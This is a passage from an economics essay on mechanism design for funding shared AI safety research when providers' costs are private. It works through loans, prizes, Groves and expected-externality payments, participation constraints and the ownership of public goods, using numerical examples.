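Setting a purchase price assumes that the provider can deliver if it chooses to. But research often fails, and a team may know its odds of success better than its funder does. In the earlier case, each attempt at a result costs 20, so a team's average cost per result depends on those odds.

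A payment of 60 on success attracts teams with at least a one-in-three chance of succeeding, which are exactly those whose average cost per result is 60 or less. It therefore has the same effect as the fixed price, and the same teams refuse it. If a result is worth 120, every attempt with at least a one-in-six chance is worth making, but a team with a one-in-four chance turns the offer down.

The funder can do much better if it can see both the spending and the success. Suppose it pays the 20 up front, asks the team for a deposit of 1, and hands back 6 if the attempt succeeds. A team accepts only if its chance of success is at least one in six, so the funder gets exactly the attempts worth making. A team with an even chance gains 2 on average, compared with 10 under the payment of 60. If the funder cuts both the deposit and the reward by nine tenths, the same teams accept and their rent also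 falls by nine tenths.

*Government Financing of R&D* (Lach, Neeman and Schankerman, 2021) works out the best loan a government can offer to entrepreneurs who know their own chances of success. Their projects are risky, but the cost and private return of each are known. Private investors can judge the chances of success and fund the best projects. The government can't judge them, but it has an unbiased estimate of how much each project would benefit others. Its best loan covers almost the whole cost and takes almost the whole private return if the project succeeds. Entrepreneurs with good odds prefer private investors, who leave them more of the profit, and those with very poor odds won't risk even the small part of the cost that the loan leaves to them. The government therefore funds the projects in between, which are worth doing but would be refused by investors, and it comes close to the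 first best.

Suppose a project costs 1 and, if it succeeds, returns 5 to its owner and another 5 to everyone else. Investors fund projects with at least a 20% chance of success. If λ is 0.25, the government should fund those with a chance between about 11% and 20%.

The scheme depends on the team doing the work. A team that takes 20 from the funder, does nothing and forfeits its deposit of 1 keeps 19. Lach and colleagues therefore add a version in which entrepreneurs can divert the money and make only a partial effort. The best policy then contains at most two contracts. One is the loan with almost no stake, which gets some neglected projects at least partly done. The other has a lower interest rate and the largest stake that entrepreneurs can afford, which gives them a reason to make the full effort. The second contract is expensive because it also attracts entrepreneurs who still make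 only the partial effort they would have made anyway.

In simulations with parameters drawn from several data sources, the loan with almost no stake was best in nearly all cases. When projects were worth 50% more to society than to their owners, the loan raised welfare in the research sector by 6.7% if a unit of public money cost 1.25, and by 4.4% if it cost 2. The exceptions were cases with large benefits to others and cheap public money, where an outright grant was best.

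Shared safety research seems closer to those exceptions, since most of its benefit goes to others. It may be an even more extreme case, because a published safety method often earns its author no money to repay a loan. The deposit and reward would still work, but only if the funder can recognize success.

Lach and colleagues also warn against paying for projects that would have gone ahead anyway. This matters when the provider is a developer that benefits from the research. Suppose it gains 60 from the result, no other developer can do the work, and the funder still values the result at 120. The developer would do the research unaided whenever its cost was below 60, but it has no reason to admit this if a subsidy is on offer. The funder's expected benefit, net of the subsidy, is highest if it offers 30. This raises the chance that the research gets done from 60% to 90%, but in two thirds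 of the cases where the funder pays, the developer would have done the research without the subsidy.

### Grants, contracts, prizes and purchase commitments

In practice, funders choose among a few familiar instruments, which differ mainly in when the funder pays and what it has to specify beforehand. *Selecting Innovation Funding Mechanisms* (Clancy, Esche and colleagues, 2026) sorts them by whether the funder can describe the problem, specify what would count as a solution, and identify capable teams in advance.

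| Instrument | When the money comes | What the funder must manage to do |
|---|---|---|
| Grant to a researcher | Before the work | Pick a capable person |
| Research contract | During the work | Describe the problem and pick a capable team |
| Prize for the best entry | After a comparison | Describe the problem and rank the entries |
| Prize for reaching a target | After success | Specify a target and check it |
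| Advance purchase commitment | As buyers take up the product | Specify the product and keep the money available |

Under an advance purchase commitment, a funder promises to top up the price of a product that doesn't exist yet. The best-known example is a $1.5 billion commitment for pneumococcal vaccines.

When only providers know their costs, funders have a reason to prefer instruments that pay on delivery. Clancy and colleagues reason that innovators can't credibly communicate what they know about their own abilities and costs, so a funder that can't tell them apart should let them select themselves. A team enters for a prize if it thinks its costs are low enough and its chances good enough. A grant paid in advance doesn't filter teams this way. In the example above, a team with a 5% chance of success would gladly accept 20 per attempt.

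But paying on delivery requires someone to define delivery, and Clancy and colleagues use AI safety as an example of a problem without a definable solution. A policymaker can recognize the danger without having a definition of a safe system or a test for whether a given system meets it. A vague target is worse than none, because the funder can claim afterwards that the provider fell short, and a provider that expects this will put in less work. For such problems, Clancy and colleagues recommend research contracts, joint ventures, and programs whose managers can move money between approaches as results come in. If the funder also can't identify good teams, it can offer a prize for the best entry.

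Carnehl, Ottaviani and Preusser (2024) reach a similar view from the grantmaker's side in *Designing Scientific Grants*. They contrast open-ended science with the Wolfskehl Prize, which was announced in 1908 for a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and awarded to Andrew Wiles in 1997. Everyone knew roughly what would count as success for that prize. When neither the funder nor the researchers can say in advance what a good result would be, an upfront grant may encourage more work than a prize. Grants also help teams that have no money of their own.

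That second advantage can be large. Suppose a prize of 60 arrives two years after the work, and a small team has to borrow at 20% a year. The prize is worth about 42 to the team when it starts, so the team needs a 48% chance of success to break even, instead of 33%. Good teams then drop out because of their finances rather than their research costs. The funder can raise the prize or pay for the work in stages. NASA chose staged payments after a contract to supply the International Space Station ran into legal trouble. It held an open competition with fixed payments for completed milestones, and SpaceX was one of the new companies that took part.

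The main weakness of grants is that funders can't easily tell a good proposal from a persuasive one, and may not see what happens to the money afterwards. Carnehl and colleagues suggest paying in stages, and judging researchers by what they did with earlier grants. A researcher who wants another grant then has something to lose. This works less well for a team that needs money only once.

The evidence for this advice seems limited. Carnehl and colleagues say that there appear to be no formal economic analyses comparing grants with other instruments. Clancy and colleagues present their scheme as a framework for narrowing the choice, and leave it to others to test whether funders who follow it get better results. Probably no single instrument suits all safety research. A test for a named capability, or a tool that has to catch a given share of attacks on a model, is specific enough for a prize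 or an auction, but research into why models deceive people is not.

### Subsidies for many firms at once

A government can subsidize research in general and let firms choose their projects, instead of buying particular results. In *Optimal Taxation and R&D Policies*, Akcigit, Hanley and Stantcheva (2022) study the best taxes and subsidies when firms' discoveries also help other firms. If firms had no private information, a subsidy equal to the benefit to others would correct the underinvestment, and prizes would reward firms for inventions that anyone can copy. In their model, however, each firm knows how productive its researchers are and how much effort it puts in, while the government sees only the firm's research spending, profits and innovations.

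A subsidy on spending then has two opposing effects. If spending and hidden effort reinforce each other, the subsidy increases effort, and the government should subsidize generously. If spending is worth much more at productive firms, the subsidy mostly raises their rent, because a productive firm can pose as a mediocre one and still do well. The government should then subsidize less, even though it knows the research would benefit others.

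Akcigit and colleagues estimated the model on American firms matched to their patents and found that productive firms get disproportionately more from each unit of research spending. The best policy lowers the subsidy rate as a firm's research spending grows and lets high-profit firms keep more of their profits. A simpler policy, which combines a flat profit tax with a research subsidy whose rate declines as spending grows, does almost as well as the unrestricted optimum.

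The part about profits fits shared safety research poorly. A lower tax on profits rewards productive firms in particular because they earn more from their inventions. If a developer gives its safety methods away, its profits are a poor measure of how good its safety team is. The result about subsidies still applies to safety research. A government can be right to subsidize the research by less than others gain from it, even when it knows exactly how much they gain.

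### A case of too much provision

In the purchases above, private information leads to too little research. It can lead to too much of a public good when the provider handles the information. In *Public Good Overprovision by a Manipulative Provider*, Celik, Shin and Strausz (2020) study a profit-seeking provider that sells a public good to two users. Everyone knows the provider's cost, but each user alone knows whether they value the good a lot or a little. Each user reports this value privately to the provider, which then announces the combined result and charges them.

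If the provider passes on the reports honestly, it supplies too little research unless both users report high values. As with the virtual cost, supplying less when users report low values makes it less tempting for others to understate theirs.

Now suppose the provider can lie about what users have reported. When both report low values, it may tell each that the other reported a high one, then supply more and charge more without either user being able to detect the lie. Users who expect this become less willing to report high values honestly, so the provider has to design a contract that gives it no incentive to lie. When high values are fairly likely, the best such contract supplies the same amount whether one user or neither has a high value, and there is still too little of the good. When high values are less likely, the best contract supplies so much when only one user has a high value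 that falsely claiming to be in that situation is unprofitable. That amount can exceed the efficient one.

How often this happens depends on how costs rise with the amount. Suppose the cost is half the square of the amount, and each user's value per unit is either 3 or 4, with a 40% chance of being 4. In the mixed case, the efficient amount is 7, an honest provider supplies 6.3, and a potentially dishonest one supplies 6.8. When the cost is quadratic like this, the amount given by the formulas never exceeds the efficient amount, whatever the values or probabilities. Manipulation reduces the shortage, but a surplus requires a cost function of a different shape.

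An institute that asked developers in confidence what a shared safety test was worth to them, and then sold it to them all, would be like Celik and colleagues' provider. The situation is different when a funder buys research from a provider that privately knows its own cost. That provider's advantage is its knowledge of the cost, and exaggerating it leads to fewer purchases.

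## Agreements among the beneficiaries to share the cost

A and B could do without an outside funder by signing a binding agreement to pay each other. In the running example, such an agreement can reach the first best, an average surplus of 86⅔, even though both costs stay private. Whether both developers sign depends on what each would get by refusing.

### Groves payments and the money they need

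Groves payments work for private costs as well as for private valuations. Suppose A's cost is 40 and B's is 70. A does the research and gains 20 after paying its cost, while B gains 60. An outsider pays A 60 and B 20, so each ends up with the full surplus of 80. If A claimed a cost of 80 instead, B would do the research at a cost of 70 and A would end up with 50. Reporting its true cost is A's best choice whatever B reports.

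The outsider pays 80 in this case and 86⅔ on average. It can recover some of this by charging each developer for taking part. A's charge may depend on B's report but not on A's own, since that would give A a reason to change its report.

Clarke's version charges each party for the harm its interests cause the others. B prefers that A do the research, which costs A 40, so B pays 40 overall. A does B no harm, so A neither pays nor receives anything. *Efficient Mechanisms under Unawareness* (2025) notes that Clarke's version never runs a deficit in the classic setting. However, B's 40 has to leave the group, because if it went to A, A would receive its own reported cost and would exaggerate it.

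Other charges waste less. *The fiscal limits of efficient trade* uses a reference price to set them, in a model where buyers have private values and sellers have private costs. With one buyer and one seller, whose value and cost are each uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, the reference price cuts the largest possible deficit from 1 to ¼ but leaves the average deficit at ⅙.

The same idea works for A and B with a reference cost of 50. The developer that does the research receives 25 less than the other's reported cost or 50, whichever is lower. The other developer pays 25 less than the first one's reported cost or 50, whichever is higher. If A's cost is 40 and B's is 70, A does the research and B pays it 25. Each developer still does best by reporting its true cost, whatever the other reports, and the payments never require outside money. When both costs are on the same side of 50, a little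 money is left over.

| Payment rule | Outside money, on average | When honesty is best |
|---|---|---|
| Groves, no charges | 86.7 needed | Always |
| Clarke's charges | 33.3 left over | Always |
| Reference cost of 50 | 8.3 left over | Always |
| Expected externality | Exactly balanced | If the other developer is honest |

No choice of charges makes a Groves scheme balance exactly in this example. The charges would have to add up to the surplus, which depends on the lower of the two costs. Because one charge is based only on A's cost and the other only on B's, their sum cannot always equal the surplus. *Balanced Ranking Mechanisms* (2016) credits the general result to Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont, who focused mainly on public goods.

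A patient outsider could instead balance the budget on average. If it made the Groves payments and charged each developer a flat 43⅓, it would lose money when the lower cost was below 33⅓, make money when it was above that, and break even over many projects. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* cites a 1991 result by Preston McAfee that such an outsider, with no private information, can make efficient trade possible when the expected gains are large.

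### Paying for the average effect

In 1979, Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet, and separately Kenneth Arrow, found how to balance the budget exactly. Under their expected-externality mechanism, telling the truth is a party's best choice on average if the others are honest. This is a weaker condition than requiring truth-telling to be the best choice whatever the others report.

Under this mechanism, each developer receives the average gain that its report brings the other, instead of the actual gain. Suppose A reports a cost of a. B will do the research only if its own cost is below a, so B's expected cost of doing it is a²/200 and its expected gain is 60 − a²/200. B pays A that amount. A likewise pays B 60 − b²/200, where b is B's reported cost. The net payment from B to A is therefore

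(b² − a²)/200

With costs of 40 and 70, B pays A 16.5. The money comes from B, so the budget balances. The amount A pays depends only on B's report, so it doesn't affect A's incentives. A developer with a cost of 40 gains 44.7 on average if it tells the truth and 42.7 if it claims a cost of 60.

The developer with the lower cost always does the research, so the average surplus is 86⅔, or 43⅓ for each developer. A developer with cost c expects

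76⅔ − c + c²/200

which falls from 76⅔ at a cost of 0 to 26⅔ at a cost of 100. The last figure is easy to check. A developer with a cost of 100 never does the research, and it pays the other (100² − b²)/200, which averages 33⅓. It keeps 26⅔ of its benefit of 60.

The simpler half-the-cost rule does equally well. It gives developers a reason to exaggerate their costs, but in equilibrium each reports 33⅓ plus two thirds of its true cost. Developers with costs of 40 and 70, for example, report 60 and 80. The lower-cost developer still does the research, and each developer's expected payoff is the same as under the expected-externality mechanism.

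This is an example of the revelation principle, which Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) explain in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*. For any equilibrium of any bargaining game, there is an equivalent mechanism in which everyone reports honestly. Economists therefore study these mechanisms to learn what any negotiation could achieve, even if nobody uses them in practice.

Both rules need a binding contract. If the costs are 90 and 95, the developer with a cost of 90 has to do the research for a payment of 4.6 and loses about 25. It agreed because it expected to gain on average, but it would now prefer to withdraw.

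### What a developer gets by refusing

Suppose each developer knows its own cost before it decides whether to sign, and that the project ends if either refuses, so a developer that refuses gets 0. Even a developer with a cost of 100 expects 26⅔ from signing, so both sign, and the agreement reaches the first best without outside money.

Now suppose that if one developer refuses, the other does the research alone whenever its cost is below 60. This happens 60% of the time, so the refuser's expected benefit is 36 (60% of 60). Any developer with a cost above about 57 then does better to refuse. If a refuser can still do the research itself when the other does not, that threshold falls to about 44.

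No payment rule can fix this without outside money. As with a hired provider, when a developer's cost falls by one unit, its expected gain must rise by its chance of doing the research. Under the efficient rule, that chance is 1 − c/100 for a developer with cost c. Adding up these increases from a cost of 100 down to c, the developer's expected gain must be (100 − c)²/200 more than that of a developer with a cost of 100. This information rent averages 16⅔ per developer, or 33⅓ for the two.

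Subtracting 33⅓ from the surplus of 86⅔ leaves 53⅓, so the rule can guarantee each developer no more than 26⅔. If each developer could get 36 by refusing, the two need 72 between them, which is 18⅔ more than the 53⅓ available. An outsider can restore the agreement by paying each developer 9⅓ to join, and no smaller average subsidy can achieve the first best.

The subsidy of 18⅔ is much less than the price of buying the result outright. A funder that always buys from the cheaper of two outside providers pays 66⅔ on average, because it must cover the whole price. The research costs A and B 33⅓ on average, so the subsidy covers a little over half of that and they bear the rest.

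Doing less research doesn't remove the need for a subsidy. If A and B agreed to do the research only when the lower cost was below 60, they would pay less in information rent, but the guarantee would rise only to 28.8 each, which is the highest possible under any unsubsidised rule and still below 36.

| If one developer refuses | A refuser with a cost of 100 expects | Subsidy needed |
|---|---|---|
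| Nobody does the research | 0 | None |
| Each decides once, without payment | 22.5 | None |
| Each waits for the other | 26.4 | None |
| The other acts if its cost is below 60 | 36 | 18.7 |
| The other acts whatever its cost | 60 | 66.7 |

The second and third rows use the results for voluntary provision. The agreement holds in both, but only narrowly when developers can wait. Those results assume that refusing reveals nothing, but in practice B may infer from A's refusal that A's cost is high and stop waiting for A to act. A's expected gain from refusing then moves towards 36.

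B wants to threaten to abandon the research if A refuses, because A would sign if it believed the threat. But if B's cost is 30, B will still want to do the research after A refuses, and A knows this. B therefore needs a way to make the threat credible, for example a funder that controls the project's computing power and has committed to cancel the project unless both join. Ownership also affects the default outcome, because it determines what each side may do without the other's consent.

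More developers can make refusal more attractive. With three developers each gaining 60, if one refused, the other two would still gain 120 together, which exceeds any possible cost. If those two could be relied on to reach their own agreement, the refuser would gain 60 without paying, so no developer would contribute. Outside funding would then have to cover the whole price, which averages 50. But if any refusal ended the project, all three would join.

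### Signing before costs are known

A and B could also sign before either knows its cost. Each then expects 43⅓ from joining. A developer that refuses expects 36 if it relies on the other to do the research, or 43.2 if it can also do the research itself when the other doesn't. Both sign in either case, although joining is better by only about 0.13 in the second. The same agreement fails if they learn their costs first.

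*The fiscal limits of efficient trade* gives the current general account of why timing matters. Participation charges have to cover the deficit that Groves payments leave. If parties already know their private information when they commit, the average charge can't exceed what the worst-off type would gain by joining. If they commit before learning it, the limit is the average gain across all types, which is higher.

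In the running example, the charges have to raise 86⅔. Before any charge, a developer with a cost of 100 would get an average surplus of 70.

| When they sign | Value of refusing | Most that two charges can raise | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing their costs | 0 | 140 | Covers 86.7 |
| Knowing their costs | 36 | 68 | Short by 18.7 |
| Before knowing them | 36 | 101.3 | Covers 86.7 |

The paper also applies this account to public goods whose cost is known but whose value to each party is known only to that party. If the parties commit early and their average total value is at least the cost, there is a rule that provides the good efficiently, never runs a deficit, and makes honest reporting each party's best choice whatever the others report.

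Even a little advance knowledge of costs can prevent developers from committing early. Suppose a developer knows only that its cost will be above 50. It expects 30.8 from joining and at least 36 from refusing, so it refuses. A and B would therefore probably have to sign before choosing a particular project. An agreement covering many future projects would help if each developer expected to be the cheaper one about half the time, but it would help less if one developer already knew that its research was usually expensive.

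Private cost information alone therefore does not cause A and B to do too little research. They reach the first best if refusal ends the project, if they commit early enough, or if an outsider adds 18⅔. They can fall short of it when refusal is attractive, costs are already known and nobody else pays.

### When the benefits are private too

Myerson and Satterthwaite proved the best-known impossibility result, which concerns a seller and a buyer who each privately know what an object is worth to them. The seller's valuation serves as a cost. If the ranges of the two valuations overlap and every value within them is possible, no voluntary, unsubsidised bargaining procedure ensures that every worthwhile trade takes place.

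Suppose a research provider's cost and a developer's value for the result are each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. They should trade whenever the value exceeds the cost, which gives an average surplus of 16⅔. Under Groves payments, the developer pays the provider's cost and the provider receives the developer's value, which leaves a deficit equal to the surplus. Charges can't recover any of the deficit, because a provider with a cost of 100 and a developer with a value of 0 gain nothing from trading and would refuse to pay. The minimum subsidy is therefore 16⅔, the entire average surplus.

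The expected-externality mechanism would balance the budget here, but as Myerson and Satterthwaite point out, a party that already knows its own valuation may expect to lose by taking part.

Without a subsidy, the best the provider and developer can do is trade only when the value exceeds the cost by at least 25. They can achieve this with a simple game in which each names a price, and they trade at the midpoint if the developer's price is higher. A provider with a cost of 50 asks for 58.3, and a developer with a value of 70 offers 55, so they miss a trade worth 20. Trade happens 28% of the time instead of 50%, but because the missed trades are the least valuable ones, the game still captures 84% of the possible surplus.

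The theorem applies only when both sides have private information. If everyone knew that the result was worth 50 to the developer, a price of 50 would bring about every worthwhile trade, since the provider would accept exactly when its cost was below 50. However, the developer would gain nothing at that price and would prefer to offer less, so the parties may not choose the first best even when they could reach it.

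Private benefits also cause no problem if the research is certain to be worthwhile. Suppose A's and B's benefits were private but known to be at least 50 each. The total benefit would always cover the lower cost, so the developers would not need to reveal their benefits. Under the expected-externality payments, a developer with a cost of 100 and a benefit of 50 would still expect to gain 16⅔, so it would sign if refusal ended the project.

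### Large groups in which everyone has a veto

Private costs are a much bigger obstacle to agreement when every party has to bear one. Rob (1989), in *Pollution claim settlements under private information*, studied a firm that has to compensate residents for pollution when each resident alone knows how much damage they suffer. Neeman (1999) explains in *Property Rights and Efficiency of Voluntary Bargaining under Asymmetric Information* that in Rob's model, if each resident can block production, each has reason to overstate the damage to get more compensation. As the number of residents grows, the claims become too large for the firm to pay and still make a profit.

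Mailath and Postlewaite (1990), in *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents*, proved a similar result for any yes-or-no decision that needs unanimous agreement. Each party privately knows how much it would gain or lose from a yes. If these gains and losses are independent across parties, then under mild conditions the chance that the group agrees to an efficient yes falls to zero as the group grows. They give an example in which this happens even though everyone knows that yes is efficient.

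Safety work that requires every developer to take part can fit this description. Suppose each developer has to contribute test results from its own unreleased models, at a private cost equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. Each gains 60, but only if all take part, so a developer's net value is between −40 and 60. The table shows what happens if no money changes hands and each developer agrees only when its cost is below 60.

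| Developers | Joint work is worth doing | Everyone agrees |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 68% | 36% |
| 5 | 78% | 8% |
| 10 | 86% | 0.6% |

Payments can improve only slightly on the last column. With two developers, the project goes ahead under the best possible rule when their costs total less than 90, which happens 40.5% of the time. In larger groups, each developer can exaggerate its cost with less risk that its own claim will stop the project. To be sure that everyone agreed, the group would have to compensate every developer as if its cost were 100, but the benefit to each is only 60.

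The outcome can be much better when the group needs just one result. *Strength in Numbers* (Xi and Xie, 2021) studies public goods with a known cost and n users whose valuations are private. The most a voluntary scheme can collect grows roughly with the square root of n, because the chance that any one report changes the decision shrinks as the group grows. If the cost grows faster than that, the chance of provision falls to zero, but a suitable rule is nearly efficient in large groups when the cost grows more slowly. Mailath and Postlewaite's result applies to costs that grow in proportion to n, while earlier work by Martin Hellwig found near-efficiency when the cost stays fixed.

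A published interpretability method is the favorable case, since it costs about the same to produce whether five developers use it or fifty. Work that every developer has to repeat on its own models has a total cost that grows with the group. These results concern very large numbers of participants, so they are more useful for identifying which kinds of work become harder to organise than for estimating how often a handful of frontier developers would fail to organise them.

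The outcome also depends on who designs the payments. *Lexicographic Robustness and the Efficiency of Optimal Mechanisms* studies a profit-seeking provider that guards against the worst cases instead of relying on probabilities. With such a provider, if the cost per user stays constant, a large group has an appreciable chance of getting the good only when nearly all its members value it highly.

If developers' costs or values are correlated, a rule can get around the impossibility results by checking each report against the others. According to Xi and Xie, Grigory Kosenok and Sergei Severinov reach efficiency this way, but the designer must know exactly how the valuations are related. Limits on payments can also remove much of the benefit of correlation. In *Pollution Claim Settlements under Correlated Information*, Pesendorfer (1998) assumes that payments can't be negative and finds a constraint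 similar to the one for independent damages.

Majority rule changes more, because it binds the parties that would have refused. Valvassori Bolgè (2026), in *Mechanism Design by a Politician*, calls the free-rider problem "at bottom, a participation problem". In the joint testing example, the five developers would approve the work 68% of the time under simple majority rule and 8% of the time under unanimity. The outvoted developers could each lose up to 40, and some authority would have to make them take part. In Valvassori Bolgè's model, the proposer is one of the parties and chooses whose support to win, so it can leave the others worse off than if the proposal had failed.

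## Who should own the research and the assets behind it

A and B could agree to share costs when a refusal ended the project, but not when a refuser could expect 36 from the other's work. Ownership helps determine which case applies. B can't continue without A's consent if A owns the computing cluster the research needs, but if nobody owns the finished result, B can use it whether or not B agreed to share the costs.

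Ownership also affects how much the parties invest before they negotiate, through what economists call the hold-up problem. Suppose A spends 50 on a test that works only with B's unreleased model. They couldn't write a contract for the test in advance, because neither knew what it would look like. Once A has spent the money, B can charge for access, and A can't get its 50 back by walking away. If A expects to hand over half of the 60 it gains from the test, it won't build the test.

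Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and John Moore developed the standard theory of ownership from this problem in 1986 and 1990. The owner decides how the asset is used if talks fail, so it gets a better deal and has more reason to invest beforehand. For ordinary private goods, this usually means the party whose investment matters most should own the asset.

If bargaining always succeeded and nobody had to invest first, ownership would affect only who ended up with the money. This is the Coase theorem. In *Property Rights and Efficiency of Public-Good Mechanisms under Asymmetric Information*, Neeman contrasts it with bargaining under private information, where the initial rights can determine whether the parties reach an efficient outcome.

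### Why the party that cares most should own a public good

Besley and Ghatak's *Government versus Private Ownership of Public Goods* shows that the usual rule changes when both parties benefit from the result whoever owns it. In its opening example, a government can improve a school at a cost of 2. The improvement is worth 1 to the government and 5 to a charity, which can't do the work itself. If the government owns the school, it will complete any improvement it has already paid for, so the charity has no reason to contribute. The government does nothing, because it would spend 2 to gain 1. If the charity owns the school, neither can finish without the other, so they split the benefit of 6 equally. The government then does the work, because its share of 3 exceeds the cost of 2.

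The general argument is similar. Suppose each unit of safety research is worth d to a developer and i to a public institute. Together they can produce b units from the work they have done. If talks fail, the owner continues alone and produces only B, because the other party's know-how leaves with it. When they split the gains from agreement equally, the developer receives

½ × [(d + i) × b + (d − i) × B]

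and the institute receives the same with i − d in place of d − i. If the institute cares more, d − i is negative, so the developer has more reason to work when its work adds little to B. That is the case when the institute owns the project, since the institute can't make full use of the developer's work alone. The institute has more reason to work when its own work adds a lot to B, which is also the case when it is the owner. Institute ownership therefore encourages both of them, even if the developer is much the better researcher.

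For example, let d be 30 and i be 90, which keeps the total benefit at 120. Each party can do one piece of research, at a cost equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. An owner left alone can use all of its own piece and half of the other's.

| Owner | Developer does its piece | Institute does its piece | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 30% | 75% | 93.4 |
| Institute | 45% | 90% | 111.4 |
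| Both, each with a veto | 60% | 60% | 108.0 |
| First best | 100% | 100% | 140.0 |

Under joint ownership, neither the developer nor the institute can continue alone, so they split everything equally. Of the three ownership arrangements, this one gives the developer the strongest incentive and the institute the weakest. If only the developer's piece mattered, joint ownership would be best, with a surplus of 54.0, compared with 43.9 under institute ownership and 31.5 under developer ownership. Besley and Ghatak also conclude that joint ownership can be better when the party that cares less does the more important work.

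Ownership makes no difference between A and B in the running example, because each values the result at 60. Whoever does the research can expect 60 from it under any of the three arrangements.

The result also requires that ownership not change later. If talks failed after the developer had done its part, the institute would do better to give the project to the developer to finish. A developer that expected this would see no difference between owning the project from the start and having the institute own it. Besley and Ghatak therefore assume that ownership is hard to transfer later, for instance because the owner has designed the project or signed contracts with staff and suppliers.

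Their evidence comes mainly from case studies of governments and charities in developing countries. Governments tend to prefer charities for social services and commercial contractors for roads, ports and water supply, where cost matters more than commitment. This fits the model, but governments could have other reasons for the same choices. The paper also applies the model to scientific collaborations, if the partners care about the outcome and not only about credit or money. Researchers whose careers depend on being named as authors may not meet that condition.

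### When somebody else should own it

The rule weakens when the research also benefits one party privately. If a safety method improves the developer's product, the developer needs to own the method to be sure of keeping that gain. Besley and Ghatak find that the investor should be the owner when this private benefit is large enough. A testing firm that gains nothing from the public result should own the project only if its own work is important enough.

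The parties may also want different versions of the project. A developer might design a test around the failures that annoy its customers, while an institute might design one around rare disasters. If the owner chooses the design after both have invested, the other party expects a less useful result and invests less. If the preferred designs differ enough, giving ownership to the party that values the project more may no longer be best.

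Equal bargaining power turns out to be essential to the original result. Schmitz (2012), in *Incomplete contracts and optimal ownership of public goods*, lets one party take a larger share of the gains from agreement. If the institute's share is π, the developer should own the project when

π × d > (1 − π) × i

With values of 30 and 90, this happens when π exceeds three quarters. If the developer is the owner, the two sides bargain over the institute's work, and an institute that bargains well keeps most of the reward for that work without owning anything. The weaker bargainer therefore needs ownership more. As in the original model, technical skill doesn't affect the choice of owner.

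Starting the talks can be expensive too. Müller and Schmitz (2017), in *Optimal Ownership of Public Goods in the Presence of Transaction Costs*, study a charity that does all the investing and must pay a fixed cost before it can negotiate with a government. In their illustration, a charity that owns the project can use 80% of its work without an agreement, so it may not bother to negotiate. If the government owns the project, only 40% of the work is usable without an agreement, and talks become worthwhile. When the charity values the good at 1, the government values it at 0.9, and talks cost 0.1, the total surplus is 0.59 under government ownership and 0.45 under charity ownership, even though the charity values the good more and makes the whole investment. If talks cost so much that nobody would start them, the charity should be the owner.

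These models describe a single negotiation, but developers and institutes deal with each other repeatedly. *Common Ownership of Public Goods* (Halonen-Akatwijuka and Pafilis, 2020) studies ownership in a repeated game. Repetition could favor an arrangement that works badly without trust, such as a mutual veto, because a party that breaks its word then has more to lose. It could also make breaking a promise more tempting, so repetition may strengthen or weaken the case for such an arrangement.

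### When the parties bargain with private information

In the cases so far, each party has known what the result is worth to the other, and their talks have succeeded whenever they took place. Schmitz (2021), in *Optimal Ownership of Public Goods under Asymmetric Information*, drops the assumption that the parties know each other's valuations and finds that technical skill matters for who should own the research after all.

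In his model, A produces an amount a at a cost of ½ × c_A × a², and B produces b at a cost of ½ × c_B × b². Both cost parameters are public. After production, each party privately learns whether a unit of the good is worth 1 or 0 to it. The probability that it is worth 1 is θ_A for A and θ_B for B, both above one half. One party, picked at random, then makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer. If they agree, they get a + b. If not, the owner can make only its own part work, and both enjoy that amount.

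Suppose A owns the assets and makes the offer. It asks B to pay b, which is what B's contribution is worth to B if B values the good. B refuses if it values the good at 0. A would have gained from including B's work for free, but it asks for money because B will probably pay. The same thing can happen when B makes the offer. As a result, the parties always use the owner's work but sometimes waste the non-owner's. The non-owner expects this and does less.

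Under A's ownership, the amounts are

a = θ_A / c_A and b = (1 + θ_B) × θ_A / (2 × c_B)

and under B's ownership the letters swap. If both parties have the same costs, the one with the higher expected value should still be the owner. If both have the same expected value, the one with lower costs should be. When these two considerations conflict, either can win. Take θ_A = 0.75 and θ_B = 0.8, so that B cares slightly more, and let B's cost parameter be 2 while A's is 1.

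| Average total surplus | A owns | B owns |
|---|---|---|
| Both know each other's values | 1.33 | 1.36 |
| Each knows only its own value | 1.23 | 1.18 |

B should own the assets in the first row because it cares more. In the second row, A should own them because it produces at lower cost and wasting its work would be a greater loss. The differences are small, and private information causes greater losses here than choosing the wrong owner does.

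### What carries over to private costs

Schmitz makes valuations private and keeps investment costs public, which is the opposite of the running example. His result still applies in one version of the private-cost problem, because the parties have already paid for their research by the time they negotiate. A's past spending doesn't affect which offers A will accept, so B doesn't need to know it. If c_A and c_B were private in his model, each party would still invest the same amount for any given cost, and the talks would fail just as often.

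The choice of owner would then depend on what the parties know about each other's costs at the start. In this model, the total surplus from each party's work is proportional to 1/c, so they can compare the two owners using each party's average value of 1/c. Private costs likewise changed nothing in the table for the developer and the institute above. But the comparison only works if the parties assign ownership before learning their costs or without trying to use that knowledge. A party that already knows its cost and wants control has reason to claim it is the better researcher. The parties then need payments that make honest claims worthwhile, and face the same participation problem as in an agreement to share costs.

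Costs that still lie ahead, by contrast, affect the talks directly. Suppose A owns an interpretability tool that needs final work by B, an institute. The work is worth 100 to A and nothing to B, and B's private cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. If B names the price, it asks for 100 and always does the work. If A names the price, it offers 50 and B refuses half the time. Letting B make the offer is enough to prevent failure here because only B's cost is private. If A's valuation were private too, talks could fail whoever made the offer.

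The cost of finishing research also weakens the argument for giving ownership to the better researcher. In Schmitz's model, finishing is free, so an owner's earlier work is never wasted. In practice, an owner is free to finish a tool but may abandon it halfway if the remaining work would cost more than the owner itself would gain.

### Dividing the right

Both sides can also hold part of a right. Neeman returns to Rob's problem of a polluting factory and the residents around it. The factory's profits are private information too, and its forgone profit is the cost of providing clean air, so this model has private costs as well as private values. As before, residents overstate the harm if each of them can forbid pollution. If the factory has an unlimited right to pollute, they must pay it to stop, so they understate the harm. Neeman's solution is to let the factory pollute up to some level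 between zero and its maximum, and have both sides negotiate from there. The incentives to overstate and understate the harm can then offset each other.

In his example with fifteen residents, efficient voluntary bargaining is possible if the factory is allowed to produce between 53.1% and 53.8% of its maximum. If returns diminish slightly more sharply, no division works. He proves that a division that works usually still works after small changes in circumstances, but a legislator would find it hard to choose a division within so narrow a range.

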